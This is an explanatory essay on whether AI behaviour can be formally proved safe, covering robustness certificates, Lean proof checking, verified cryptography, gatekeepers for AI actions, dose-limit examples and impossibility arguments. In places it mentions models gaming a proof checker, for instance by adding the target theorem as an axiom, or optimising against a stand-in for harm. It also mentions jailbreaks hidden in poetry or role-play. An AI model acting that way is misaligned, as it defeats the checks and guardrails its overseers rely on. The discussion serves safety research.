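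The formula comes from finding the worst network that fits the observed p. That network flags everything on one side of a flat boundary at distance σΦ⁻¹(p) from the original image. Moving the image to the boundary puts half of its noisy copies on the other side, so the majority disappears at exactly that distance. Cohen and colleagues showed that no other network with the same p can lose its majority at a shorter distance.

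The proof takes p as given, but in practice people have to estimate it by running the network on noisy copies. If the network flags all 688 copies, they can conclude with 99.9% confidence that p is at least 0.99, because a smaller p would produce such a run less than once in 1,000 attempts. The certificate is therefore also statistical, but it avoids the main weakness of testing on patients. The testers' own program generates the noise from a known distribution, so they don't have to assume that future noise will resemble past noise.

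Smoothing works for networks of any size, since it uses only their outputs. In one of Cohen and colleagues' experiments, a large image classifier was correct and provably stable on 49% of test photographs for changes up to 0.5. But the guarantee applies only to the majority vote, so it would not hold for a hospital that ran the network once on the clean image. More noise allows a larger radius but hides detail, and at σ = 0.5 it could easily hide a faint shadow on a lung.

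### Compact proofs from interpretability

Local robustness is a claim about inputs close to a given one. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to prove a network's average accuracy over all its inputs. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what algorithm a network's weights implement. The idea is that someone who understands the algorithm can prove that it works without checking each input.

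"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" studies 151 very small transformers trained to pick the largest number from a short list. With four numbers from 0 to 63, there are about 16.8 million possible lists, so a computer can prove a network's exact accuracy by running it on all of them. This brute-force proof requires no understanding of how the network works, but it becomes infeasible for longer lists or larger vocabularies. A shorter proof can use the fact that the network pays most attention to the largest number and then copies it, so the proof only has to bound how often the attention or the copying goes wrong.

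The researchers tried 102 proof strategies. Shorter proofs generally gave weaker bounds, but a more faithful account of the network's mechanism gave stronger bounds for proofs of the same length. This suggests that the length and strength of a proof could measure how well someone understands a network.

The main obstacle was what they called structureless errors. A real network only approximates the neat algorithm that researchers find in it, and the differences have no pattern that a short proof can use, so the proof must assume that they combine in the worst way. For example, 10,000 errors of size 0.001 could add up to 10 if they all had the same sign. If their signs were random and independent, the total would typically be about 0.1. These errors build up as they pass through a network, so it is unclear whether compact proofs can work for networks much larger than these.

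### Heuristic estimates

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that studies AI safety, proposes giving up the worst-case assumption. In *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022), Christiano, Neyman and Xu ask for a general method that estimates mathematical quantities from arguments that fall short of proof. The method would presume that two quantities are unrelated until someone points out a connection.

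Suppose a network produces a dangerous output only when ten of its units are active together, and each is active on one input in ten. In the worst case, the ten units are always active at the same time, so these facts guarantee only that the dangerous output occurs on at most 10% of inputs. If we assume the units are independent, the estimate is 10⁻¹⁰. A million tests would probably show no failures whether the true rate was 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻⁷, so they couldn't distinguish the two. If we then find that two of the units always switch on together, the estimate rises to 10⁻⁹.

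Mathematicians already reason like this about prime numbers, treating them as if they were scattered at random except for known patterns. Their estimates are often accurate, but one overlooked connection can make an estimate badly wrong. This risk is especially worrying in a trained network because training can create connections between units that nobody has looked for. The three researchers also had no general rule for combining such arguments that met all their requirements.

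In 2024, Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton tested related ideas by estimating how often small language models would produce specific rare tokens. One method fitted a probability distribution to the models' internal activity and extrapolated from it. The other searched for inputs that produced the token and then corrected the estimate for the effect of the search, as some tests for rare failures do. Both methods did better than ordinary random sampling, and the search did best. A heuristic estimate might still help where no search can find an example, but it doesn't give a hospital a guarantee.

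### Stability is not correctness

A hospital could run a verifier on each new X-ray to check whether small changes to the pixels would alter the model's answer. This would be useful if the hospital were worried about image compression or sensor noise, but it wouldn't show whether the answer is right. A program that flags nobody would pass the check on every image. A model that recognises the hospital from the metal token in the corner may also pass, because the token remains clearly visible when each pixel changes by one grey level. A new scanner at hospital B may also change images by far more than the proof allows.

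Proofs of stability don't show that a network's answers are correct, so researchers also compare the answers with human labels on test images. The best-verified network's score of 66.04% is the share of 10,000 test images for which its answer matched the label and was proved stable. Extending this score to new images requires assuming, as with any test score, that the images are sampled independently from the same distribution. Hoeffding's inequality would then give a margin of about 1.4 percentage points at 95% confidence. Neither the proofs nor the margin covers images from a different distribution.

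Proofs are more informative when people can write down what they want. The inputs to ACAS Xu include distances and speeds, so its designers could describe a dangerous approach with a few inequalities. It is harder to prove that following the network's advice keeps two aircraft apart, because that also depends on how they move. For text, even the set of inputs is hard to describe. One problem set in the competition converts sentences into lists of 30 numbers and draws a box around the lists for versions of a sentence that keep its meaning. α,β-CROWN proved that the classifier gave the desired label throughout 418 of these boxes and found counterexamples in the other 662. Some of the counterexamples may be harmless, because a point in a box may not match any sentence that someone could write.

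For X-rays, a hospital can state some useful properties that do not involve small changes to the image. It could ask for a proof that the flag on a particular image stays the same whatever appears in the corner where technicians place the token. This would show that the token did not decide that flag. But the staff would have to suspect the token first, and they would need another proof for each shortcut they thought of.

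No such list is equivalent to the property that hospital B most wants, which is that the model flags an X-ray exactly when it shows pneumonia. Nobody has a formula over pixel values for "shows pneumonia", which is why developers train networks on radiologists' labels. If someone found a formula that a computer could evaluate, the hospital could use it to diagnose patients and wouldn't need the network.

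## Can each output be proved correct instead?

For some tasks, unlike reading X-rays, people can state exactly what counts as a right answer. They can then check each answer instead of verifying the network. The model supplies a proof with each answer, and a small program called a checker accepts or rejects the proof. George Necula and Peter Lee proposed a version of this for ordinary software in 1996, called proof-carrying code. Whoever supplies a program attaches a proof that the program obeys the recipient's safety rules.

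Suppose a model claims that the greatest common divisor of 84 and 30 is 6, and supplies the numbers −1 and 3 as its proof. The checker confirms that 6 divides both 84 and 30, and then that

(−1 × 84) + (3 × 30) = 6

If a model answers that the greatest common divisor of 84 and 30 is 6, that answer can be proved correct even if the model guessed it. The number 6 divides both 84 and 30. Any number that divides both must also divide 3 × 30 − 84, which equals 6, so no common divisor can be larger than 6.

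This works because the checker is sound, meaning that it never accepts an invalid proof. Let q be the share of a model's proofs that are valid, and s the share of the invalid ones that a checker wrongly accepts. The share of accepted proofs that are invalid is then

(1 − q)s / (q + (1 − q)s)

If s is 0, every accepted proof is valid, so an unreliable model only wastes time. If s is even one in 1,000, the model's reliability matters. When 90% of its proofs are valid, about one accepted proof in 9,000 is invalid, but when only 1% are valid, about one in 11 is. A model rewarded in training for passing the check may also learn to produce invalid proofs that the checker accepts.

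### Self-proving models

In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (2024), Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues define a self-proving model by two guarantees. First, on inputs from a given distribution, the model must, with at least a stated probability, give a correct answer and get the checker to accept it. Second, on every input, the checker must have at most a small stated probability of accepting a wrong answer from any model, however it was trained.

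The definition includes that small probability because it allows interactive proofs, in which the checker asks the model random questions and a wrong output can pass by chance. If a wrong output passes one round of questions half the time, it passes 20 independent rounds less than once in a million attempts.

The researchers trained a small transformer to find greatest common divisors and prove them in the way shown above. It nearly always found the right divisor, but when it was trained only on examples of accepted proofs, it could prove about 60% of its answers. Adding the intermediate steps of the calculation to the examples raised this to more than 90%.

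Only the first guarantee depends on the distribution. On unfamiliar inputs, the model may prove fewer of its answers, but the checker is no more likely to accept a wrong one. Hospital B would like its pneumonia model to respond to distribution shift in the same way, by giving fewer answers rather than more errors.

### How Lean checks a proof

Most mathematical claims need a more general checker than one for divisors. Lean is a programming language in which people write both mathematical statements and their proofs. This line states and proves that adding a whole number to itself always gives an even number:

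`theorem double_even (n : Nat) : ∃ k, n + n = 2 * k := ⟨n, (Nat.two_mul n).symm⟩`

Everything before the sign `:=` is the statement, which claims that for any natural number n there is a k such that n + n = 2 × k. The proof comes after the sign and consists of a value for k and a reason why that value works. Lean's kernel, the small core program that does the final checking, goes through it as follows:

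1. It treats n as an arbitrary natural number and assumes nothing else about it.
2. The statement calls for a number k. The proof offers n, and the kernel confirms that n is a natural number.
3. It puts n in place of k, which leaves the claim n + n = 2 × n.
4. It looks up `Nat.two_mul`, a library theorem that has already passed the same kind of check, and gets 2 × n = n + n. The suffix `.symm` swaps the two sides.
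5. It compares the result with the claim from step 3. They match, so it accepts the theorem.

These steps cover infinitely many numbers. If a model had output n + 1 as the value of k, step 3 would have left the claim n + n = 2 × (n + 1). The comparison would then have failed, and the kernel would have rejected the proof. A rejection doesn't show that the statement is false, since another proof may succeed.

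Real proofs can be thousands of times longer, and people rarely write out every step. They use commands that search for the steps automatically, or they ask an AI system to find them. The kernel checks the finished proof the same way, whatever produced it. When Google DeepMind (2024) introduced AlphaProof, a system that writes proofs in Lean, it cited this check as an advantage of formal languages over ordinary language, in which models can produce plausible but wrong steps.

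A Lean file can still compile without proving what its reader thinks it proves. *AXLE* (2026), which describes an online service for checking Lean proofs, explains that the language lets authors define new notation and add new axioms. A model could, for example, add the theorem it has to prove as an axiom and then cite it. The service's strict tool therefore requires a separate file containing the intended statement. It accepts a proof only if the statements match and the proof uses no axioms beyond three from Lean's standard library. The tool relies on the kernel having checked everything in the file, so a file that installs unchecked results directly could still pass. Stricter tools exist to guard against this.

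### Proofs about working software

AI agents now write proofs about programs that people use. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (Ho, Fournet and colleagues, 2026) describes how agents helped verify 16,700 lines of code for encryption that should withstand quantum computers. The Lean development is 237,000 lines long, about 14 for each line of code. The ratio is much higher in *SafeJIT* (2026), which covers a program that translates other programs into machine code as they run. It reports about 485,000 lines of Lean for 6,500 lines of C, about 75 to 1. Software generated about 69,000 of those lines automatically, and without them the ratio is 64 to 1.

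The agents sometimes fail. *ShannonProver* (2026) reports that even strong language models failed on proofs as complex as those for US government encryption standards. The models sometimes re-proved facts they had already established, or gave up. The paper's own system breaks each theorem into smaller ones and works on several at once. Failures waste time but do no other harm, because the checker rejects every invalid attempt.

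In November 2026 Google DeepMind presented AlphaProof Code, which it had used to verify libsignal, the library that handles encryption in the Signal messaging app. WhatsApp and Google Messages use the same encryption protocol. The work took four weeks. Pushmeet Kohli and Swarat Chaudhuri, researchers at Google DeepMind, say nobody had formally verified the implementation of such a widely used protocol before, with or without AI.

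The agents worked on the compiled library, which consists of processor instructions, rather than on its source code. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*, they first defined in Lean what each instruction does and how memory and Linux processes behave. They then wrote just over 1.2 million lines of Lean about the protocol's mathematics and 5.3 million more to show that the instructions implement it.

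People have to trust far less than this. Libnanews' *Signal* puts the specification and the description of the machine at about 26,000 lines, or one line for every 250 lines of proof. That is still a lot to get right, enough to fill a 520-page book at 50 lines a page.

ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) reports that researchers and AI models wrote the specifications together and that human experts reviewed every one. Agents later audited the proof and flagged 1% of the codebase for people to review again. To test the method, the team put two previously fixed bugs back into a separate copy of Signal's code. In both cases the system produced a machine-checked proof that the altered version was insecure.

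This was a useful test, because a proof doesn't show that code is correct if the specification is so weak that broken code also satisfies it. But the test covers only two bugs, both already known, so the specification could still permit a fault that nobody has thought of.

### What people still have to trust

A checked proof replaces trust in the model with trust in a few other things, most importantly the specification. Suppose someone asks for a program that sorts a list, but specifies only that the output must be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets that specification, and a checker would rightly accept a proof that it does. The specification should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input.

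Similar mistakes in cryptography are harder to spot. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) argues that as proofs become easier to produce, the main shortage will be of experts who can judge whether a specification captures what people meant. Its example is a machine-checked result about the difficulty of a mathematical problem that some new encryption relies on. The result uses its own definition of "NP-hard", so a reader can't tell what it implies about real encryption without studying that definition.

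The AlphaProof Code team came to the same view from experience, writing that "once proofs become cheap, the hard question is what to prove" and that most of their effort went into specifications. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero, 2026) says that AI output can't compromise the soundness of its results, because the kernel checks every proof. This is right about the proofs, but an AI system that also writes the specification could prove an irrelevant theorem, and any checker would accept it. According to Xataka's *Verificar el código de Signal era un reto que llevaba años*, Chaudhuri told *Wired* that his team wants to avoid an arrangement in which AI sets the goals and also proves that it has met them, like a student who writes the exam.

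People also have to trust the proof's assumptions. The Signal proof assumes, without proving it, that the lowest-level cryptographic components work as specified, and it doesn't cover the rest of the app. Tom's Hardware notes that the proof probably wouldn't reveal code added to the app to copy messages before encryption.

The choice of object to verify also matters in *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (Shlyakhtun, Gryzlov and colleagues, 2026). The paper covers parts of a compression library into which someone smuggled a back door in 2024. Its 22 theorems show that those parts use memory safely when given suitable inputs. Trying to prove this also exposed a fault in how the code handled empty input. But the theorems concern a simplified form of the C source code, and the attacker hid the back door in test files and build scripts, so a reader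 of the C source wouldn't have found it. Working from the compiled program, as DeepMind did, closes that gap as long as users run the same compiled program.

A proof about machine code also assumes that the processor description correctly states what each instruction does. The last assumption is that the checker is correct. Lean's kernel is small, and programmers have written several independent versions of it, so a disagreement between them can reveal a bug. If a proof passes several kernels on different machines, an error in checking is unlikely. Running more kernels doesn't fix a bad specification, because they would all accept a valid proof of the wrong statement.

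### Proof of where an answer came from

Some proofs show which model produced a reply, but not whether the reply is true. *zkLLM* (2024), by Sun, Li and Zhang, describes one such method. A company first publishes a short code that commits it to one set of weights. It can later prove that a model with those weights produced a given output from a given input, without revealing the weights. For a model with 13 billion parameters, producing a proof took less than 15 minutes.

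This would help hospital B if it feared that a supplier had replaced the approved pneumonia model with a cheaper one. But if the approved model wrongly flags a healthy patient, the supplier can still produce a valid proof that the model gave that output.

Such proofs also depend on components that are assumed to be correct. SP1 is a system that proves that an ordinary program ran correctly, and a project on Reservoir, the registry of Lean packages, verifies part of SP1. According to its page, the project assumes, among other things, that the Lean software and an existing formal description of the processor are correct. The project also proves that the constraints it analyzes are exactly the ones that SP1's code generates, so its proofs can't be about the wrong constraints.

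### Is a computer-checked theorem known a priori?

Philosophers began to argue about computer proofs after Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem in 1976. The theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. Appel and Haken reduced the problem to nearly 2,000 cases, which a computer took more than 1,000 hours to check, and no human could go through the whole calculation.

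In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), Thomas Tymoczko concluded that mathematicians know the four-colour theorem empirically. A traditional proof is surveyable, meaning that a person can follow each step and see why it holds. The four-colour proof is missing some of those steps, and mathematicians fill the gap with the result of an experiment run on a computer. Tymoczko compared this to a story about Simon, a brilliant Martian whose results always seem to hold up. Mathematicians come to rely on him so much that they accept "Simon says" as a step in a proof.

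A language model that announces a theorem without proving it is like Simon, because people have to trust it. A checker removes that need. But nobody can survey the 6.5 million lines about Signal either, so Tymoczko's argument also applies to the checker's result.

Tyler Burge gave the main reply in *Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds* (1998). He distinguished what a person needs to form a belief from what justifies it. A mathematician reading a long proof relies on her eyesight and her memory of earlier steps. We still call her knowledge a priori, because seeing and remembering give her access to the argument without being premises in it. Burge thought the same could hold for testimony. In his view, people are entitled to accept an intelligible message from an apparently rational source unless they have reason to doubt it. A computer's output can qualify as such a message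 because it reflects reasoning, whether the machine's or its designers'.

Burge's entitlement disappears when there are specific grounds for doubt, and anyone who has seen a language model produce a convincing but false proof has such grounds. So even on his view, a user of these models needs the checker. It is less clear what to say about someone who accepts the checker's result because its kernel has had few bugs and computers rarely make arithmetic errors. Her reasons are evidence about how the world happens to be, so by the ordinary definition her justification is at least partly empirical. Burge can answer that she doesn't need those reasons, but an engineer deciding whether to release an encryption library would want them.

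### Proofs that nobody reads

Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis made a more practical objection in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, also from 1979. They argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem only after colleagues have read its published proof, taught it, simplified it and used the result elsewhere, and that many published proofs turn out to be wrong along the way. They thought proofs about programs were too long and dull for anyone to do this. They doubted that a programmer should feel much reassured if he gave a 300-line program to an automatic verifier and returned hours later to find a 20,000-line proof and the word "VERIFIED".

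They imagined about 67 lines of proof for each line of code, which is close to the ratio in *SafeJIT*. Their objection has weakened since then, because people no longer have to examine each proof to have grounds for believing it. One small kernel checks every proof written in Lean, so people can examine the kernel instead, and mathematicians and engineers around the world have reason to look for its faults.

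The objection still applies to specifications. De Millo and his colleagues also warned that a real program's specification may be as long and complicated as the program, and the 26,000 trusted lines for Signal support this. According to Infobae's *Google DeepMind usó IA para verificar matemáticamente la seguridad del cifrado* (2026), DeepMind is releasing its specification and proof, so other cryptographers can look for mistakes. Encryption used by billions of people will probably attract such readers, but a specification for one hospital's scheduling software might be read only by its author.

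### Programs as physical things

James Fetzer raised a different problem in *Program Verification* (1988). The word "program" can refer to an abstract procedure or to something a physical machine carries out. People can prove theorems about the procedure, but they can learn what the machine will do only from experience. Fetzer concluded that no proof can guarantee how a running program will behave. Many computer scientists replied angrily that they had never claimed otherwise.

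Both sides could accept a conditional version of the Signal result, that the library has the stated security properties if the processor carries out its instructions as the Lean definitions describe. Whether the chip in a particular phone does this is an empirical question. In 1994 a mathematician discovered that Intel's Pentium processor gave wrong answers to some divisions. A fault like that in a phone's chip could make the phone insecure even though the theorem is true.

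So we still rely on past regularities continuing, but this is much safer than relying on the pneumonia model. Engineers design processors to a written specification and test them against it, and the processors then run the same few hundred kinds of instruction trillions of times a day. This gives engineers good evidence about how a chip will handle the next instruction.

### Outputs with no specification

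Some of the outputs a model might give a doctor do have a specification. CURB-65, for example, scores the severity of pneumonia by giving one point each for confusion, raised blood urea, fast breathing, low blood pressure and being 65 or older. If a model outputs a score of 3 for a 70-year-old patient with raised urea and 32 breaths a minute, a checker can confirm that the score follows from those findings.

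The checker can't confirm the clinical findings. Someone had to count the patient's breaths and decide that she wasn't confused, and the score applies only if she has pneumonia. A proof can show that a recommendation follows from the findings, but it can't show that the pneumonia flag is correct, because the flag is itself one of the findings.

Hospital B could instead have the model write a paragraph explaining its flag and have a second model judge whether the explanation is convincing. But the second model will sometimes accept a bad explanation, so s is no longer 0 and the first model's reliability matters again. The two models may also fail on the same kinds of cases, especially if their developers trained them on similar images. The second model would then be most likely to approve the first one's mistakes on the patients where the hospital needs help.

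A radiologist's second reading, a CT scan or the course of the illness could give the hospital better evidence about whether the flag was right. The model can't attach any of these to its output, and each gives information about the patient that isn't in the X-ray or the network's weights.

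## Can proofs cover what a model does in the world?

A proof about a network's outputs, or about one answer, doesn't show what happens to a patient when someone acts on the model's answer. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending proofs to outcomes by adding a mathematical description of the system's surroundings.

### World model, specification and verifier

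Guaranteed Safe AI is the paper's name for a family of approaches with three components:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world around it. It is separate from the learned model, and people may write it by hand.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

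The guarantee can be a proof that the system never violates the specification, or an upper limit on the probability that it does. Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options for each component by how much safety they would provide. World models range from a black-box simulator trained on data to a model verified against the laws of physics. The weakest verifiers are ad hoc tests, which they consider too weak for safety-critical systems.

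*Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026) uses "gatekeeper" to mean a framework through which a powerful AI system must act. In the simplest version, the system proposes an action with a proof, and the gatekeeper allows the action only if the proof is valid. Nobody has to understand the learned model, because the verifier can check its outputs one at a time.

### A drug-dose limit

Suppose a learned model at hospital B orders an antibiotic that nurses inject into pneumonia patients every 12 hours. Too much of the drug in the blood damages the kidneys. The hospital's specification is that the drug's concentration in the blood must never exceed 40 milligrams per litre (the numbers are invented for this example).

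The world model contains two claims about patients. The drug spreads through at least 20 litres of body fluid, so a dose of D milligrams raises the concentration by at most D/20 milligrams per litre. The body also removes at least half of the drug between doses.

The learned model proposes 400 milligrams per dose for a patient who has none of the drug in her blood. The first dose raises the concentration to at most 20. If the peak after any dose is at most 40, then at most 20 remains when the next dose is due, and the next peak is at most

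40/2 + 400/20 = 40

So no peak can exceed 40, however many doses the patient receives. The gatekeeper checks this argument and releases the order. If the learned model proposes 500 milligrams, the world model allows peaks of 25, 37.5 and then 43.75. No valid proof exists, so the gatekeeper sends the order to a pharmacist.

The specification leaves a lot out. It would allow an order for no antibiotic, or one that added a second drug with the same effect on the kidneys. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a simple stand-in for harm may work in normal situations but fail when an AI system optimises against it. A model rewarded for killing bacteria quickly might learn to add the second drug.

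### Has the problem only moved?

In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a software engineer who maintains a widely used testing program, supports formal verification as one part of AI safety but thinks its advocates claim too much. His main objection to Guaranteed Safe AI is that "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit", because someone still has to show that the world model matches the world.

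The dose example supports him. The figure of 20 litres is a claim about human bodies, and the proof adds no evidence for it. Suppose a patient has exactly 20 litres of fluid, but her kidneys are failing, so her body removes only a fifth of the drug between doses. Her peaks are then 20, 36 and 48.8, and the third dose exceeds the limit even though the proof contains no mistake.

Other critics compare this with the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to check the spacecraft's software for internal faults, but they had no proof that the landing would succeed.

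Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every strategy for making AI safe depends on beliefs about the world, and that a world model makes those beliefs explicit. This is a real advantage. A pharmacist who reads the hospital's two assumptions can see that they don't suit a patient with kidney failure, which she couldn't learn from the learned model's weights. But an explicit assumption can still be false, and some assumptions are much harder to write down than these. One of the paper's own examples is a medical diagnosis system whose world model is a model of the human body and whose specification is that the system diagnoses diseases precisely. Applying that specification to the pneumonia model would require the missing formula for "shows pneumonia".

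The paper also suggests including doubts about the world model in the guarantee. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system that provably meets the specification for n steps should meet it in the real world with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε at one in 1,000, the formula gives 98.6% for a week's course of 14 doses, but only 37% for 1,000 doses across the hospital. These figures are lower limits, since a wrong world model doesn't always lead to harm. By the rule of three, the hospital would need about 3,000 independent doses without a departure from the world model to support an ε of one in 1,000.

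Hatfield-Dodds also objects that large models have far too many weights to reason about. This is a good argument against trying to verify a language model directly, but it doesn't apply to a gatekeeper that checks only the proposed action. He welcomes using AI to write verified software, though he doubts that such software will match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. Reading X-rays may be one of those tasks.

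### Models that are right without being exact

Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 paper, replies to critics that a world model has to be correct but doesn't have to be exact. She wants a sound overapproximation, a model that allows everything that can happen and possibly much that can't.

The hospital's two assumptions cover, for example, a patient who has 30 litres of fluid and removes 70% of the drug between doses. Her peaks on 400 milligrams level off at about 19 milligrams per litre, well below the 40 that the world model allows, so the proof is correct for her even though nobody knows her exact figures. The same method can handle human behaviour, which nobody can predict precisely. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing a range of things people might do and requiring the proof to hold for each, without estimating how likely they are.

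The disadvantage is that the gatekeeper refuses actions that would have been safe. This patient could take 700 milligrams per dose and stay below 34. But under the world model, the peak could reach 52.5 on the second dose, so the gatekeeper would refuse the order.

Soundness is also an empirical claim, as the patient with failing kidneys shows. The hospital could widen the world model to include her, and to be safe it might allow for patients who remove none of the drug. But then it could never prove more than two doses (800 milligrams) safe over the whole course. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that anyone can build overapproximations that are both sound and useful for the problems that matter. Whether that is true depends on the field, because engineers have tight limits on how a processor or a motor behaves, but nobody has them for how a reader will respond to a chatbot's advice.

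Steve Omohundro, another co-author, emphasises that people can design systems to be easy to verify. He and the physicist Max Tegmark had proposed machines that make DNA but provably cannot make dangerous sequences. Hatfield-Dodds took this to require proving that a sequence is safe for humans, and said such a proof would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro answers that a biosafety board would keep a list of permitted sequences, and the machine would provably make nothing else.

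That is much easier to prove, since comparing a sequence with a list requires no knowledge of biology, so Omohundro's design answers the objection about the machine. The board would still have to judge which sequences are harmless, and researchers would have to wait for its approval before making a new one.

### Would a real guarantee need a monitor?

Dalrymple and colleagues combine the proof with monitoring. In their example of a self-driving car, monitors check during use whether the world model's assumptions still hold, and the car switches to a backup if they don't. Ammann's 2026 plan also includes monitoring as an extra layer of defence. Hatfield-Dodds thinks monitoring is an excellent idea, but says it would be pointless for anyone who believed they had a guarantee.

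He is right if a guarantee means that harm can't happen. But the dose proof shows only that if patients have at least 20 litres of fluid and remove at least half the drug between doses, the concentration never exceeds 40. Monitoring provides evidence about whether a patient meets those conditions. The patient with failing kidneys would have a concentration of 16 just before her second dose, while the world model allows at most 10. A blood test then would reveal the problem before her concentration exceeded 40.

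A monitor can't always prevent harm. Suppose someone enters a child's prescription under an adult's record, and the child has only 8 litres of fluid. The first dose raises the concentration to 50, so a blood test afterwards comes too late.

The hospital can do better by including monitoring in the proof. Suppose nurses measure the concentration before every dose and give 400 milligrams only if it is at most 20. The dose adds at most 20, so the peak is at most 40. This proof doesn't depend on how fast the kidneys work. The patient with failing kidneys receives her second dose when her concentration is 16, and it peaks at 36. It is still 28.8 when the third dose is due, so the nurse withholds that dose.

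Monitoring still matters here because the proof for this patient depends on the measurements. The hospital has replaced a doubtful assumption about her kidneys with a better-supported one about the accuracy of its blood tests. It still assumes that she has at least 20 litres of fluid. Hatfield-Dodds's remark is therefore a fair complaint about the name "guaranteed safe", which suggests that no conditions remain, but it doesn't refute conditional guarantees.

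### ARIA's change of plan

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder, has funded work on these ideas since 2024 through its Safeguarded AI programme, which David Dalrymple initially directed. The original plan was to show that AI could be useful in safety-critical work under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers.

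In November 2025 the programme stopped its search for a team to develop specialised AI for the workflow. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models had improved faster than he expected. He thought they would soon have many of the skills the team was supposed to develop, and that he probably would not have selected any of the applicants anyway.

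Ammann, who now directs the programme, says £18 million intended for training AI systems went instead to tools for mathematical modelling and proof. Her second reason for the revised plan of May 2026 is that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now focuses on making society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect connections between parts of the power grid and other infrastructure.

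This doesn't show that gatekeepers are technically impossible. ARIA didn't report building one that failed, and the first reason for the change was that AI had become better at the necessary work. ARIA still hopes to apply the programme's methods to balancing energy grids and designing clinical trials.

But the change doesn't support the original claims either. A firewall handles digital messages whose format engineers have defined, so its world model is far simpler than a model of a patient. ARIA had practical reasons for starting there, including faster feedback and the growing threat of cyberattacks. Success would show that AI can help produce verified software, which critics such as Hatfield-Dodds already favour, but it would reveal little about whether anyone can write a sound and useful world model for medicine.

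### Rice's theorem

Others go further than these critics and argue that mathematics rules out proofs of AI safety. An article from the Ukrainian news outlet РБК-Україна, *8 квадрильйонів років на перевірку*, cites a 1953 theorem to claim that nobody can guarantee an AI system will behave safely in every situation.

Rice's theorem applies to any property that depends on what a program does rather than how its code is written, and that some programs have and others lack. It states that no checker can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether the program has that property.

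No checker can always determine whether a program would ever order a lethal dose. Suppose one could. Take any program P and write a new one that runs P, ignores its result and then orders a lethal dose. The new program orders the dose if and only if P finishes, so the checker could be used to find out whether any program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that this is impossible. If a program could always predict whether others finish, someone could write a program that runs the predictor on itself and then does the opposite of the prediction.

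Rice's theorem assumes programs that may run forever with unlimited memory. A fixed pneumonia network does a limited amount of arithmetic on each image and then stops. There are finitely many possible images of a given size, so a computer could in principle check them all. In practice this would take far too long, and because verifying networks is NP-complete, there may be no fast method for the hardest cases. The obstacle is computing time, which Rice's theorem doesn't address.

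The theorem also doesn't prevent a proof about one particular program, such as the one about Signal's encryption library. Engineers can make a program safe in a given respect without analysing it. If they add a last step that replaces any dose above 400 milligrams with zero, the program can't order more than that, whatever the rest of it does.

The theorem implies that a gatekeeper that receives arbitrary programs from an AI agent, and never approves an unsafe one, must fail to approve some safe ones. Proponents of gatekeepers can accept this, because they already plan to refuse anything that comes without a valid proof.

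### Vassilev's proof about guardrails

In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Apostol Vassilev (2025), a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), offers an impossibility proof about chatbots. He considers guardrails, the filters and rules meant to block prohibited requests, and concludes that for any finite set of guardrails, some prompts will evade it. A journal published the article in May 2026.

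His proof adapts a version of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem that the mathematician Gregory Chaitin published in 1974. It first assumes that prompts can be of any length. There are then infinitely many prohibited prompts, because someone can always lengthen one by adding a harmless sentence. Now take a number n and consider the statement

"every program that outputs the prompt x is longer than n"

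Some prohibited prompts can only be output by programs longer than n, since there are only finitely many programs of length n or less. Suppose a checker could prove this of a particular prompt. We could then write a program that searches through all prohibited prompts and all possible proofs, and outputs the first prompt for which the checker accepts a proof. The length of this program is fixed, except for the roughly log₂ n bits needed to write down n. For large n, the program is therefore shorter than n, yet it outputs a prompt that supposedly requires a program longer than n. This is a contradiction, so when n is large, the checker can't prove that any particular prompt requires a program longer than n.

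This argument shows that the checker can't prove how complex certain prompts are, but a guardrail only needs to recognise that they are prohibited, which the argument doesn't rule out. For example, a filter that blocks every prompt containing the word "bomb" will do so however complex the prompt is. A filter that blocks everything is also finite, and no prompt evades it. That filter would be useless, but Vassilev's proof doesn't require guardrails to let useful prompts through. The proof therefore doesn't show that attacks will succeed because their complexity is unprovable.

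Vassilev's second theorem covers real systems, which limit the length of a prompt. For such a system, someone could in principle list every prohibited prompt. He points out that there aren't enough resources on Earth to test every prompt, which is a good practical argument but has nothing to do with incompleteness.

Vassilev's conclusion may still be true of ordinary chatbots. He describes attackers who hide requests in poetry, role-play or pictures made of text characters, and he cites tests in which attacks on AI agents almost always succeeded. But this evidence comes from observing attacks, and it doesn't extend to every purpose-built system. If the hospital's gatekeeper accepts only a whole number of milligrams from 0 to 400, engineers can check all 401 possible orders, and an order can't contain text that hides a request.

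In June 2026, NIST (2026) presented the proof as support for continuously monitoring and updating AI systems. It recommends that organisations keep searching for new attacks, update their guardrails against them, and prepare to limit the damage when an attack succeeds. NIST quotes Vassilev as saying the goal is to make attacks cost more than attackers can afford.

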